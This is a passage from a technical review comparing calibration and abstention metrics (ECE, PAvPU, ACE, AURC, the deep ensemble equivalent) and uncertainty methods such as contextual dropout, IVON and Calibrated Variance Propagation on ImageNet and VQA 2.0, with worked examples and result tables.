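| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| True gap | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Measured gap, 20 bins | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Measured gap, 400 bins | 0.042 | 0.050 |

Model B is better calibrated, but looks worse with 400 bins because each bin holds only 100 answers.

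Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal among real BiT networks. After temperature scaling, the ECE was almost a linear function of the error rate, but the slope could be positive or negative depending on the number of bins. The same networks could therefore be used to argue that more accurate models are better or worse calibrated. The debiased estimator described earlier should remove most of this bias, but not the dependence on accuracy in |a − q|, which remains even with unlimited data.

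### Plotting accuracy and calibration together

One remedy is to report accuracy and calibration error separately. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate and looked for Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The set of Pareto-optimal models rarely changed when they switched to another version of the ECE, even when the ranking by ECE alone changed.

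If a more accurate model and a better calibrated one are both Pareto-optimal, the plot does not show which is the better choice. It also does not reveal the constant-confidence trick of Chidambaram and Ge, which matched or beat every other method they tested on both accuracy and ECE.

Chidambaram and Ge's calibration-sharpness diagram does show the trick. It plots accuracy against confidence, as a reliability diagram does, and adds a band around the curve. At each confidence level, the width of the band is the average proper score over all classes minus the part that comes from miscalibration of the top answer. A second curve shows how often the model gives each level of confidence. For the vision transformer, constant confidence and histogram binning both had wide bands. However, the diagram does not control for accuracy, because wrong answers also widen the band.

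Another approach is to estimate how much of a score accuracy explains and subtract it. Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's NLL or Brier score from its error rate, then reported the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the line predicts an NLL of 0.80 at an error rate of 20%, a model with that error rate and an NLL of 0.75 has a residual of −0.05, which is better than predicted. On this measure, the model families compared much as they did on ECE.

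A model's residual depends on the other models in the study, because adding or removing a few can move the line. The true relationship may also be curved. For example, three calibrated models with constant confidence and error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% have squared differences of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.21, and the best straight line leaves residuals of about −0.003, 0.007 and −0.003. The middle model looks worse than the others, although none of the three is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Finally, if training improvements tend to raise accuracy and improve confidence together, the regression treats their shared effect as an effect of accuracy.

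Moskvichev and Sejdinovic also note that a model can have a low loss because of its accuracy rather than its calibration. They tested their kernel measure on a ResNet with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet and a vision transformer with 85.1%. The transformer was better calibrated by the kernel measure, but the ResNet was better calibrated by a binned estimate of full calibration. The binned estimate is unreliable with 1,000 classes, so the disagreement is weak evidence against either ranking. The kernel measure still doesn't hold accuracy fixed, because if more of the answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy at 0.9 changes.

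### The deep ensemble equivalent

Ashukha and colleagues took a different approach and expressed each method's benefit as a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well:

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_ensemble(l) ≥ CLL_method(k)

Here k is the number of forward passes the method averages, l is the number of independently trained networks, and CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, for which higher is better. The value of l can be fractional because the researchers interpolate between ensemble sizes. They also give upper and lower bounds based on how much results vary among ensembles of the same size.

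A score of 3 means that the method does as well as three separately trained networks. This is easier to understand than a difference of 0.02 in log-likelihood, and it allows comparisons between datasets on which the log-likelihoods themselves differ greatly. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and 50 passes, the scores were:

| Method | How it obtains its networks | Deep ensemble equivalent |
|---|---|---|
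| Snapshot ensemble | Saves the network at the end of each of many learning-rate cycles | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | Saves networks during short cycles after ordinary training | 1.5 |
| Variational inference | Learns a Gaussian for each weight and draws from it | 1.2 |
| K-FAC Laplace | Fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network | 1.0 |

Fifty passes with any of these methods therefore performed worse than five with separately trained networks. Snapshot ensembles did much better on small images. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots performed as well as 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule they used on ImageNet was unsuitable. The variational results also predate IVON, so they are weak evidence of how well variational learning works today.

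The score cannot fall below 1, so a method that is much worse than a single ordinary network gets the same 1.0 as a method that matches it. The score also depends on the kind of ensemble used for comparison. By the figures given earlier, a single ResNet-50 with 50 random crops would score about 10 against ensembles given only the central crop, but less against ensembles that are also given random crops.

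The deep ensemble equivalent measures a method's total benefit in a convenient unit. It doesn't separate confidence from accuracy, because it is computed from the calibrated log-likelihood, which closely follows accuracy.

Comparing systems of similar accuracy tests more directly whether ensembles have a special advantage in estimating uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that single larger networks could reproduce deep ensembles' gains in uncertainty estimates. This suggests that much of the ensembles' apparent advantage comes from a general improvement in prediction. Ensembles are still useful, because training several small networks may be easier than training one large one.

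### Comparing models on matched outcomes

Researchers can't always find two models of equal accuracy. Yang and colleagues propose Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), which equalises the outcomes instead. They developed it for language models that answer questions in text, but the calculations need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether it is correct. ACE compares the same two models in three ways.

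The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly, so the two models have the same accuracy on these questions. In the experiments, this kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

The distribution-aligned view keeps all the questions and gives the more accurate model's answers new weights. If model A has accuracy a_A and model B has a lower accuracy a_B, the weights for A's answers are

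right answers: a_B / a_A

wrong answers: (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, ACE counts each of A's right answers 0.75 times and each wrong one twice. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40, so A's weighted accuracy is 60%, the same as B's. ACE computes the ECE and Brier score with these weights.

In the candidate-aligned view, both models evaluate the same pool of answers, including each other's. This requires extra queries for a language model, but an ImageNet classifier already gives a probability to every class, so the same comparison would need no further computation.

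The effect can be large. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Yang and colleagues asked two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 to state their confidence as a number:

| Qwen2.5 version | Accuracy | ECE, all answers | ECE, instance-aligned | ECE, distribution-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 |
| 72 billion parameters | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 |

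The larger model is clearly better calibrated on its own answers. The two models are nearly equally calibrated on the questions that both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly, and the larger model looks worse calibrated after reweighting.

Yang and colleagues call such a change of order a ranking reversal. They found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons across different models, datasets, metrics and views, but only 122 of them persisted in at least 95% of resamples of the questions. Under a stricter test, which required clear differences in opposite directions before and after alignment, at least one view reversed the ECE ranking in 31 of 120 cases. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

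The method also works with partial credit, so it could be used on VQA 2.0. The instance-aligned view keeps questions on which both models' answers earn the same credit, and the distribution-aligned view matches the share of answers at each level of credit. Yang and colleagues tried this on programming problems, where credit was the share of tests a program passed. Before alignment, the larger Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 8.0 percentage points lower than the smaller model's. After alignment, it was 5.9 points higher in the instance-aligned view and 8.5 points higher in the distribution-aligned view.

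### Why matching outcomes can break calibration

Selecting or reweighting answers based on whether they were right changes a model's accuracy but not its confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model can look miscalibrated.

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is zero. Reweighting its answers to give 60% accuracy raises its ECE to |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2. This increase comes entirely from the reweighting, which produces a mixture of answers that the model's user will never see.

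The result can be misleading even when both models are perfectly calibrated. For example, model A always has confidence 0.8 and is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model B always has confidence 0.6 and is right on 60 of the questions A gets right, and on no others. Both models are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, so each has an accuracy of 75% on these 80 matched questions.

| Comparison | ECE of model A | ECE of model B |
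|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0 | 0 |
| Matched questions only | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| B reweighted to 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |

Model A seems better than model B in the instance-aligned view and worse in the distribution-aligned view. The second result depends entirely on the choice of target accuracy, since reweighting B to A's accuracy would favour A by the same amount.

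The reweighting assumes, as Yang and colleagues state, that if model A were less accurate, its right answers would keep their present distribution of confidence, and so would its wrong ones. This could be true of a model that is always very confident, but it is false for one that lowers its confidence when questions get harder, as a well-calibrated model should.

The analogy with causal inference that Yang and colleagues use to justify the weights also has a weakness. In a medical study, researchers may adjust for age because age can affect both who receives a treatment and who recovers. The correctness of an answer is a result of which model was used, not a cause of it, so it resembles an effect of the treatment more than a patient's age. Adjusting for correctness therefore removes part of the difference between the models.

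Yang and colleagues present ACE as a companion to the ordinary ECE and Brier score. They do not consider any one view a complete solution, so they argue for reading the views together. They say a conclusion is more stable when the views agree, and that it depends on how one matches the models when the views disagree. They recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default, the instance-aligned view as a check on it, and the candidate-aligned view for diagnosis.

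In the example of the two calibrated models, the views disagree, so comparing them would warn the reader of a problem. Agreement between the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both select or weight answers by outcome and can therefore share the same distortion. In 79% of cases, the two views agreed on whether the ECE ranking reversed, but this does not show that the reversals were correct.

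The matched questions are still useful for the narrower purpose of comparing the models' confidence on shared mistakes. If two models answer the same questions wrongly, one with an average confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.6, the first gives its user less warning of those errors. This is true whether or not either model is miscalibrated.

### When to count accuracy and when to hold it fixed

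Accuracy should count when someone is choosing a whole system. A person who asks a phone about a photograph benefits from a right answer whether it comes from a better network or from better abstention. Coverage at a fixed risk, effective reliability and the calibrated log-likelihood reflect both improvements, so they suit this choice.

Minderer and colleagues estimated how much accuracy and calibration each matter by assigning penalties to errors and abstentions. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower overall penalty at every tested ratio of the two penalties, as long as the models abstained on no more than 70% of images. Other pairs gave similar results. A ResNeXt network with 3 points less error than a vision transformer still usually had the lower overall penalty, although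 the transformer's ECE was 0.03 lower.

This test probably understates the value of calibration because it compares the models at the same rate of abstention. If both must abstain on their least confident 20% of images, only the ranking of the images matters, and exaggerating every confidence score without changing the ranking would not affect the result. The scores themselves matter to a user who sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of abstaining.

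Suppose the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for an abstention, so that a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.9. One model is right 85% of the time and always has confidence 0.95, so it answers every question and its average penalty is 1.5. Another is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.80, so it never answers and its average penalty is 1. The less accurate model has the lower penalty, but recalibrating the other would remove the difference, because its confidence would fall to 0.85 and it would never answer either.

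Accuracy should stay fixed when the claim is about the confidence score itself. The simplest way to do this is to keep the model's answers unchanged. Whitehead and colleagues did this when they added a trained selector to CLIP-ViL, so the whole gain in coverage came from a better ranking of the same answers.

For methods that do change answers, researchers can take one model's answers and compare two sources of confidence in them. In the earlier example of a deep ensemble, the first network called a wall "white" with a probability of 0.55, while the ensemble's answer was "tan" and it gave "white" a probability of 0.325. Either number can serve as confidence in the answer "white". If researchers do this for every test image, both sets of scores cover the same right and wrong answers, so Ashukha and colleagues' objection to comparing AUROCs no longer applies.

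This comparison is better suited to evaluating ranking than calibration. The ensemble's probability for "white" may be right on average over all images but too low for the images that the first network calls "white", because that network's answer is itself evidence about the colour. The comparison also does not measure how many errors the ensemble would have corrected, so measuring that benefit requires a separate evaluation of the complete ensemble.

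## Published comparisons on ImageNet and VQA 2.0

Higher accuracy, a better overall level of confidence and extra computation can each contribute to a reported gain in uncertainty estimation. Three published comparisons show this in tests of contextual dropout, variational learning with the IVON optimiser, and Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP).

### PAvPU and its dependence on accuracy

Fan and colleagues evaluated contextual dropout with a measure called PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty". Mukhoti and Gal introduced it in 2018 for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, and they applied it to small patches. For classification and VQA, whole answers take the place of patches. The method marks each answer as certain or uncertain, and

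PAvPU = (right and certain answers + wrong and uncertain answers) / all answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. If it marks 5 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones as uncertain, its PAvPU is (65 + 12)/100, or 77%. If it marks every answer as certain, its PAvPU is 70%, the same as its accuracy. Rearranging the formula separates the two contributions:

PAvPU = accuracy + share that is wrong and uncertain − share that is right and uncertain

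In the example, PAvPU is 70 + 12 − 5 = 77, which exceeds accuracy by 7 points, the net benefit of the markings.

This difference still depends on accuracy. Suppose a model marks 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones as uncertain. At 70% accuracy, its PAvPU is 75.5%, which is 5.5 points above its accuracy. At 80% accuracy, its PAvPU rises to 82%, but the difference shrinks to 2 points because there are fewer errors to mark. If two models are equally good at identifying their errors, the more accurate one therefore has the higher PAvPU but the smaller difference.

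A model also maximizes its expected PAvPU by marking an answer as uncertain only if it is more likely wrong than right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, for example, marking it as certain adds 0.6 to the count on average, and marking it as uncertain adds 0.4. This strategy is of little use to someone who can tolerate only one error in 100.

The result also depends on the threshold between certain and uncertain predictions. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, set a threshold on the entropy of the predicted probabilities, halfway between the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones. They also turned the measure into a training loss, which pushes a network towards being certain when right and uncertain when wrong.

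*Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) sets the threshold at the median uncertainty, so half the patches always count as uncertain. As *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) points out, PAvPU then cannot exceed 1 − |α − 0.5|, where α is the share of accurate patches. The limit is 80% if 70% of patches are accurate, but only 60% if 90% are. PAvPU with a median threshold can therefore fall as a model becomes more accurate.

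### The significance test for certainty

Fan and colleagues decide whether an answer is certain with a statistical test. They run the network several times with random dropout masks and find the two answers with the highest probabilities. They then test whether the gap between these probabilities differs from zero by more than chance variation between passes would explain. For softmax outputs, they use a paired t-test on K passes:

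t = average gap / (standard deviation of the gap / √K)

The answer counts as certain if the test's p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05. Fan and colleagues argue that a p-value is easier to interpret than entropy, because nobody knows how high entropy must be to count as uncertain. They checked that the sampled probabilities were roughly normal, as the test requires, and got similar results with a test that does not require normality.

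However, the test's result depends on the number of passes. Suppose the gap averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 passes, t is 1.5 and the answer counts as uncertain, but with 100 passes, t is 3.3 and the same answer counts as certain. With enough passes, almost every answer counts as certain, so PAvPU approaches accuracy.

The test also measures whether the top answer is stable, not whether it is probably right. If a network gives "white" a probability of about 0.41 and "tan" about 0.39, with little variation between passes, the test marks "white" as certain despite the low confidence. Multiplying all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change t, so the test is largely insensitive to the overall level of confidence, which makes PAvPU in this form a weak measure of calibration.

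The test for VQA models with sigmoid outputs instead treats the probabilities of the two answers as independent. Both probabilities come from the same passes with the same masks, so they may well be correlated. Suppose "white" averages 0.64 and "tan" 0.60 over 20 passes, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The paired test gives a t of 4.0 and marks the answer as certain, but the independent test gives 1.3 and marks it as uncertain. PAvPU values for ImageNet and VQA 2.0 are therefore not comparable.

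Results on CIFAR-100 show how much the test can affect PAvPU. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout had an accuracy of 79.0% and a PAvPU of 61.5%, compared with 80.9% and 81.6% for the Bernoulli version of contextual dropout. If every answer from the ordinary dropout model had been marked as certain, regardless of the test, its PAvPU would have been 79.0%. The gap in PAvPU would then have shrunk from 20 points to 2.5, of which 1.8 come from the difference in accuracy.

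### Contextual dropout on ImageNet and VQA 2.0

For ImageNet, Fan and colleagues added dropout to a pretrained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the training images). They also trained a version with contextual dropout from scratch for 90 epochs. The last column below is PAvPU minus accuracy.

| Dropout | Accuracy | PAvPU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.75% | not given | – |
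| Gaussian | 69.46% | 72.86% | 3.40 |
| Contextual | 70.03% | 74.68% | 4.65 |
| Contextual, from scratch | 70.29% | 76.47% | 6.18 |

Contextual dropout raised PAvPU by 1.82 points over Gaussian dropout. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.57 of these points, and better marking of predictions as certain or uncertain accounts for the other 1.25. Since higher accuracy would normally shrink the difference in the last column, contextual dropout seems to have marked errors better on ImageNet. The reported error ranges for contextual dropout are about 0.1 points, but the Gaussian baseline has no reported range. The larger gain with training from scratch is harder to interpret because there is no Gaussian model trained the same way.

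The added networks increased the number of parameters from 11.70 to 11.88 million, so the gain doesn't come from a much larger model. The time per training step rose from 1.50 to 1.64 seconds.

For VQA 2.0, Fan and colleagues used MCAN, a transformer with 62 dropout layers. They trained it on the training questions and tested it on all 214,000 validation questions. To allow for partial credit, they counted an answer with 0.6 credit as 0.6 of a right answer and 0.4 of a wrong one. That answer adds 0.6 to the PAvPU count if it is certain and 0.4 if it is uncertain.

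| Dropout | Accuracy | PAvPU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Bernoulli | 66.95% | 70.04% | 3.09 |
| Monte Carlo, Gaussian | 66.96% | 70.77% | 3.81 |
| Concrete | 66.82% | 71.02% | 4.20 |
| Contextual, Bernoulli | 67.42% | 71.65% | 4.23 |
| Contextual, Gaussian | 67.35% | 71.62% | 4.27 |

Concrete dropout learns one dropout rate per layer and uses it for every input, so comparing it with contextual dropout shows the effect of adapting the rates to the input. The Bernoulli version of contextual dropout has a PAvPU 0.63 points higher than concrete dropout, but 0.60 of those points come from higher accuracy. Because the gap between PAvPU and accuracy tends to shrink as accuracy rises, contextual dropout may still be slightly better at marking its errors as uncertain, probably by a few tenths of a point. Its advantage over Monte Carlo dropout with fixed rates is clearer, because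 only 0.47 points of the 1.61-point difference in PAvPU come from higher accuracy.

The study reports no ECE, NLL or risk-coverage results on either benchmark, so its claim of better uncertainty there rests on PAvPU. The log-likelihoods it gives for smaller datasets are puzzling. On handwritten digits, a model with 99.1% accuracy has an average log-likelihood of −1.45, as if it typically gave the right digit a probability of only 0.23. These figures may not have been calculated from the model's ordinary softmax outputs.

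### Variational learning on VQA 2.0

Wieczorek and colleagues' study of variational learning for VQA measured coverage at low risk, which is closer to what someone who must avoid errors needs. They posted the preprint in 2025 and published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026.

The table compares the usual AdamW optimiser with IVON for fine-tuning three pretrained networks on VQA 2.0. The networks are ViLT and the base and large versions of BEiT-3. It gives accuracy and coverage at 0.5% risk, averaged over three training runs.

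| Method | Passes | ViLT: accuracy, C@0.5% | BEiT-3 base: accuracy, C@0.5% | BEiT-3 large: accuracy, C@0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 69.30%, 5.03% | 73.60%, 10.35% | 78.59%, 21.63% |
| IVON, mean network | 1 | 69.63%, 6.77% | 73.84%, 14.08% | 78.96%, 25.32% |
| AdamW with dropout | 64 | 69.66%, 10.44% | 73.46%, 13.07% | 78.41%, 25.28% |
| IVON, sampled | 64 | 69.71%, 13.81% | 73.79%, 18.10% | 78.89%, 28.13% |

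With BEiT-3 base, sampled IVON could answer 18.10% of the questions at this risk, compared with 10.35% for AdamW, although its accuracy was only 0.19 points higher. The improvement has three sources:

- Training with IVON and using the mean network added 3.7 points at no extra cost per answer.
- Averaging 64 samples added 3.1 points.
- Subtracting the standard deviation from the average added 1.0 point.

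The 0.19-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gain in coverage, because a model usually gains accuracy mostly on questions it is less sure about. An ensemble of three AdamW networks was 1.1 points more accurate than a single one but gained only 5.5 points of coverage. An effect of accuracy can't be strictly ruled out, however. On about 106,000 test questions, a difference of 0.19 points amounts to about 200 right answers, while a model that answers 18.10% of the questions at 0.5% risk can lose only about 96 points of credit. The extra right answers could therefore have produced the whole gain if they had all replaced very confident errors.

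The 64-pass dropout baseline controls for computation at test time. IVON's coverage was 5.0 points higher than this baseline's with BEiT-3 base, 2.9 points higher with BEiT-3 large and 3.4 points higher with ViLT. Training with IVON took between 0.8% and 4.2% longer than with AdamW. For BEiT-3, the baseline randomly skips whole layers, whereas the most common form of dropout switches off individual units. For ViLT, the IVON version combines sampled weights with dropout, so its result is not purely variational.

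Wieczorek and colleagues tuned IVON more than AdamW. They searched for good IVON settings but mostly used published ones for AdamW, though they did search over AdamW's learning and dropout rates for ViLT. More tuning of AdamW might have narrowed the gap for BEiT-3. For both optimisers, they chose when to stop training by the average coverage at risks from 1% to 5%. Coverage at low risk began to decline earlier in training than accuracy did with both optimisers, so stopping at the best accuracy would have hurt abstention.

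Other methods improved calibration about as much as IVON did. With BEiT-3 base, AdamW had an ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.018 for sampled IVON and 0.019 for dropout with 64 passes. Vector scaling lowered AdamW's ECE to 0.017 with a single pass. With vector scaling added, sampled IVON had an ECE of 0.008 and dropout had 0.010.

Vector scaling also improved AdamW's coverage at 0.5% risk, from 10.35% to 13.16%, while sampled IVON's rose only from 18.10% to 18.66%. The gap shrank from 7.8 to 5.5 points, so this simple correction accounts for less than half of IVON's advantage. Temperature scaling could not have had this effect on a model with sigmoid outputs.

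Choosing the thresholds on the test questions doesn't explain the gain either. When Wieczorek and colleagues chose thresholds on validation questions for a risk of 0.5%, the risk on the test questions with BEiT-3 base was 0.47% for both AdamW and sampled IVON. With BEiT-3 large, it was slightly above the target, at 0.57% for AdamW and 0.60% for sampled IVON.

Sampled IVON's gain in coverage over AdamW was larger on questions with more possible answers. With BEiT-3 large at an overall risk of 1%, coverage rose from 56.1% to 58.9% on yes/no questions, from 6.5% to 13.2% on questions about numbers, and from 20.0% to 26.7% on "other" questions.

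### Subtracting the standard deviation

For abstention, Wieczorek and colleagues score each answer by its average probability across the samples minus the standard deviation. For example, if answer A has an average of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and answer B, to a different question, has 0.97 and 0.01, their scores are 0.94 and 0.96. The selector therefore accepts B before A, even though A has the higher average. If the sampled probabilities follow a normal distribution, about 84% of them lie above the score, so the score is a cautious estimate of the probability. This assumption is only approximate near 1, where the distribution cannot be symmetric.

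The subtraction raised coverage at 0.5% risk from 17.15% to 18.10% with BEiT-3 base, from 27.09% to 28.13% with BEiT-3 large, and from 13.35% to 13.81% with ViLT. At 5% risk, it made almost no difference and slightly lowered coverage for both BEiT-3 networks. It gave no consistent benefit with dropout, perhaps because the network does not learn that variation directly during training. Because the benefit was not consistent, the dropout baseline uses the plain average.

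The lower scores are systematically underconfident, so Wieczorek and colleagues compute the ECE from the plain average. The calibration and coverage they report for sampled IVON therefore come from two different confidence scores. A user who wants both calibration and coverage would have to keep the two scores or recalibrate the lower one.

### Calibrated Variance Propagation on ImageNet

In June 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues compared CVP, which needs only one pass, with several alternatives that need similar compute. They used ResNet-50 networks that the developers of IVON had trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over five training runs. "Time" is relative to one pass with sampled weights.

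| Method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AURC × 100 | C@0.5% | C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 3.48% | 0.89 | 6.26 | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| With temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 1.34% | 0.88 | 6.28 | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| 2 samples | 2.0 | 76.4% | 1.18% | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| 4 samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 1.60% | 0.89 | 6.49 | 10.3% | 23.0% |
| Linearised propagation | 2.6 | 77.2% | 1.43% | 0.88 | 6.28 | 10.1% | 23.3% |
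| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 1.40% | 0.86 | 6.18 | 10.8% | 23.8% |

Averaging two samples gave the best ECE of the methods compared here, but the lowest accuracy and the worst NLL, AURC and coverage at 1% risk. Averaging two noisy networks apparently brought confidence close to accuracy while making the answers worse. Averaging four samples gave better answers but a higher ECE. The ECE may have risen because accuracy rose while average confidence fell, which would make the network slightly underconfident.

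Temperature scaling reduced the mean network's ECE to 1.34%, slightly below CVP's 1.40%, in about a third of CVP's running time. It also produced most of the increase in coverage at 0.5% risk. CVP's coverage was 10.8%, only 0.6 points higher, and both figures have a standard error of 0.5 points. The evidence therefore doesn't show that CVP improves calibration or low-risk coverage over temperature scaling on ImageNet.

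CVP does have the best AURC, but it is also the most accurate method. With accuracy a, a perfect ranking on a large test set has an AURC of

(1 − a) + a · ln a

The lowest AURC possible at each model's accuracy, multiplied by 100, is 2.82 for the mean network and 2.75 for CVP. Subtracting these values from the published AURCs leaves an excess AURC of 3.44 for the mean network and 3.43 for CVP, a difference smaller than the rounding of the published figures. The AURC gain on ImageNet is about what 0.3 points of extra accuracy would produce without better ranking. The extra accuracy is useful, but it is not evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

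Results on other measures were similar. Coverage at 5% risk was 58.4% for the mean network and 58.6% for CVP. Effective reliability at a penalty of 50 was 11.2 for the mean network and 10.7 for CVP.

The comparison with sampling also favours CVP because CVP, linearised propagation and temperature scaling all fit their corrections on the same held-out images, while the sampled predictions get no correction. Fitting a temperature to the average of four samples would probably have improved their NLL and ECE, but it would not have changed their accuracy, which is lower than CVP's.

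### Calibrated Variance Propagation on VQA 2.0

On VQA 2.0, CVP improved low-risk coverage with almost no change in accuracy. These results are also averages over five training runs:

| Method | BEiT-3 base: accuracy | ECE | C@0.5% | C@1% | ViLT: accuracy | ECE | C@0.5% | C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 73.8% | 3.83% | 13.8% | 22.1% | 69.2% | 7.72% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| 2 samples | 73.3% | 2.53% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 68.0% | 2.90% | 7.6% | 13.2% |
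| 4 samples | 73.5% | 2.15% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 68.6% | 2.06% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| CVP | 73.8% | 3.17% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 69.3% | 3.69% | 10.8% | 17.4% |

With BEiT-3 base, CVP raised coverage at 0.5% risk from 13.8% to 17.3% (standard errors 0.4 and 0.3 points). CVP and the mean network use the same trained weights and have the same accuracy, so most of their answers are probably identical. The gain is therefore good evidence that CVP ranks answers better. Temperature scaling left both coverage figures for BEiT-3 base unchanged, so a better overall level of confidence cannot explain the gain.

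The paper's most striking VQA result is that ViLT's coverage at 0.5% risk rose to 10.8%, from 2.6% with the earlier linearised method. But the low starting point is unstable. The mean network's 2.4% has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the earlier VQA study measured 6.8% for a ViLT mean network trained with IVON. Coverage at 1% risk is more reliable. It rose from 13.3% to 17.4%, so about four percentage points is a better estimate of the improvement than eight, though still a substantial gain.

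On VQA 2.0, sampling had a lower ECE than CVP with both networks, using either two or four samples, even though it had no fitted correction. A user who wants accurate probabilities might therefore prefer sampling, while one who wants to abstain on the right questions would do better with CVP.

Most of the benefit disappears at higher risk levels. At 5% risk, CVP raised coverage from 49.4% to 49.7% with BEiT-3 base and from 37.7% to 38.4% with ViLT.

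On VQA 2.0, the linearised method took twice as long as the mean network and had almost the same accuracy and coverage. Estimating variances is evidently not enough if they affect the prediction only at the output. Wieczorek and colleagues removed CVP's changes one at a time to see which mattered, averaging the results over six combinations of network and dataset. The complete method covered 19.1% of inputs at 0.5% risk. Coverage fell to 16.3% without the new rule for normalisation layers, to 17.4% without the more exact rules for nonlinear functions, and to 16.6% when one variance factor at the output replaced the separate factors for different layers.

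CVP fits more factors than temperature scaling does, but this alone doesn't explain its results. Adding the same kind of factors to the linearised method raised its average coverage only from 15.4% to 15.6%.

### What the same computation could buy

Both studies tested BEiT-3 base on VQA 2.0 with IVON-trained networks from the same source, so their results are roughly comparable. The mean networks in the two studies perform almost equally well. The CVP figures are averages over five training runs, and most of the others are averages over three.

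| Method | Networks trained | Passes per answer | Accuracy | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 | 73.60% | 10.35% | 18.55% | 47.93% |
| AdamW, vector scaling | 1 | 1 | 73.67% | 13.16% | 20.84% | 48.16% |
| AdamW, trained selector | 1, plus the selector | 1 | 74.26% | 18.75% | 26.53% | 51.31% |
| IVON, mean network | 1 | 1 | 73.84% | 14.08% | 21.98% | 49.57% |
| CVP | 1 | 1, taking 2.3 times as long | 73.8% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 49.7% |
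| AdamW ensemble | 3 | 3 | 74.70% | 15.84% | 23.66% | 51.33% |
| IVON, sampled | 1 | 64 | 73.79% | 18.10% | 24.66% | 49.76% |
| IVON ensemble, sampled | 3 | 192 | 74.18% | 18.34% | 25.70% | 51.16% |

CVP comes close to the coverage of 64 samples with about a thirtieth of the computation per answer. The sampling method in this comparison subtracts the standard deviation. Without that step, sampling reached 17.15% coverage at 0.5% risk, almost the same as CVP.

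The AdamW ensemble answered more questions than sampled IVON at 5% risk (51.33% against 49.76%) but fewer at 0.5% risk (15.84% against 18.10%). The ensemble's accuracy was 0.9 points higher, which helps most when a model may accept many moderately confident answers. At 0.5% risk, a few very confident errors matter more. The same reversal occurred with BEiT-3 large, but with ViLT, sampled IVON answered more questions at both risk levels.

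The methods in this comparison don't use equal computation. The ensemble needs three training runs, and sampled IVON needs 64 passes per answer. CVP is the stronger competitor at 0.5% and 1% risk, where it covers more questions than the ensemble. It also needs only one training run and takes slightly less time per answer.

Combining methods reduces the differences further. With BEiT-3 large, an ensemble of three AdamW networks with dropout reached 38.12% coverage at 1% risk, slightly more than an ensemble of three sampled IVON networks, which reached 37.97%. Both ensembles need 192 passes per answer. IVON's advantage at low risk is clearest when a user can train only one network.

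Small differences between ensembles may also be noise. With BEiT-3 base, the sampled IVON ensemble had an effective reliability of 10.98 at a penalty of 100, while single IVON networks averaged 13.90, even though the ensemble was better on most other measures. At this penalty, about 31 more answers with no credit would produce the difference.

The trained selector is a stronger competitor to both variational methods. It needs a second stage of training but only one pass per answer. With BEiT-3 base, it had higher coverage than sampled IVON at all three risk levels. With BEiT-3 large, its coverage at 0.5% risk was 31.67%, compared with 28.13% for sampled IVON.

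This comparison is also flawed. A selector of this kind leaves the VQA model's answers unchanged, but the accuracy in its row is 0.66 points higher than that of plain AdamW. The selector was therefore probably attached to a different trained network, and some of its advantage may come from that network's higher accuracy. A clean test would attach selectors to the AdamW and IVON networks in the other rows. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest training a selector on top of a variational model, but neither study tried it.

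## Confidence on images and questions unlike the training data

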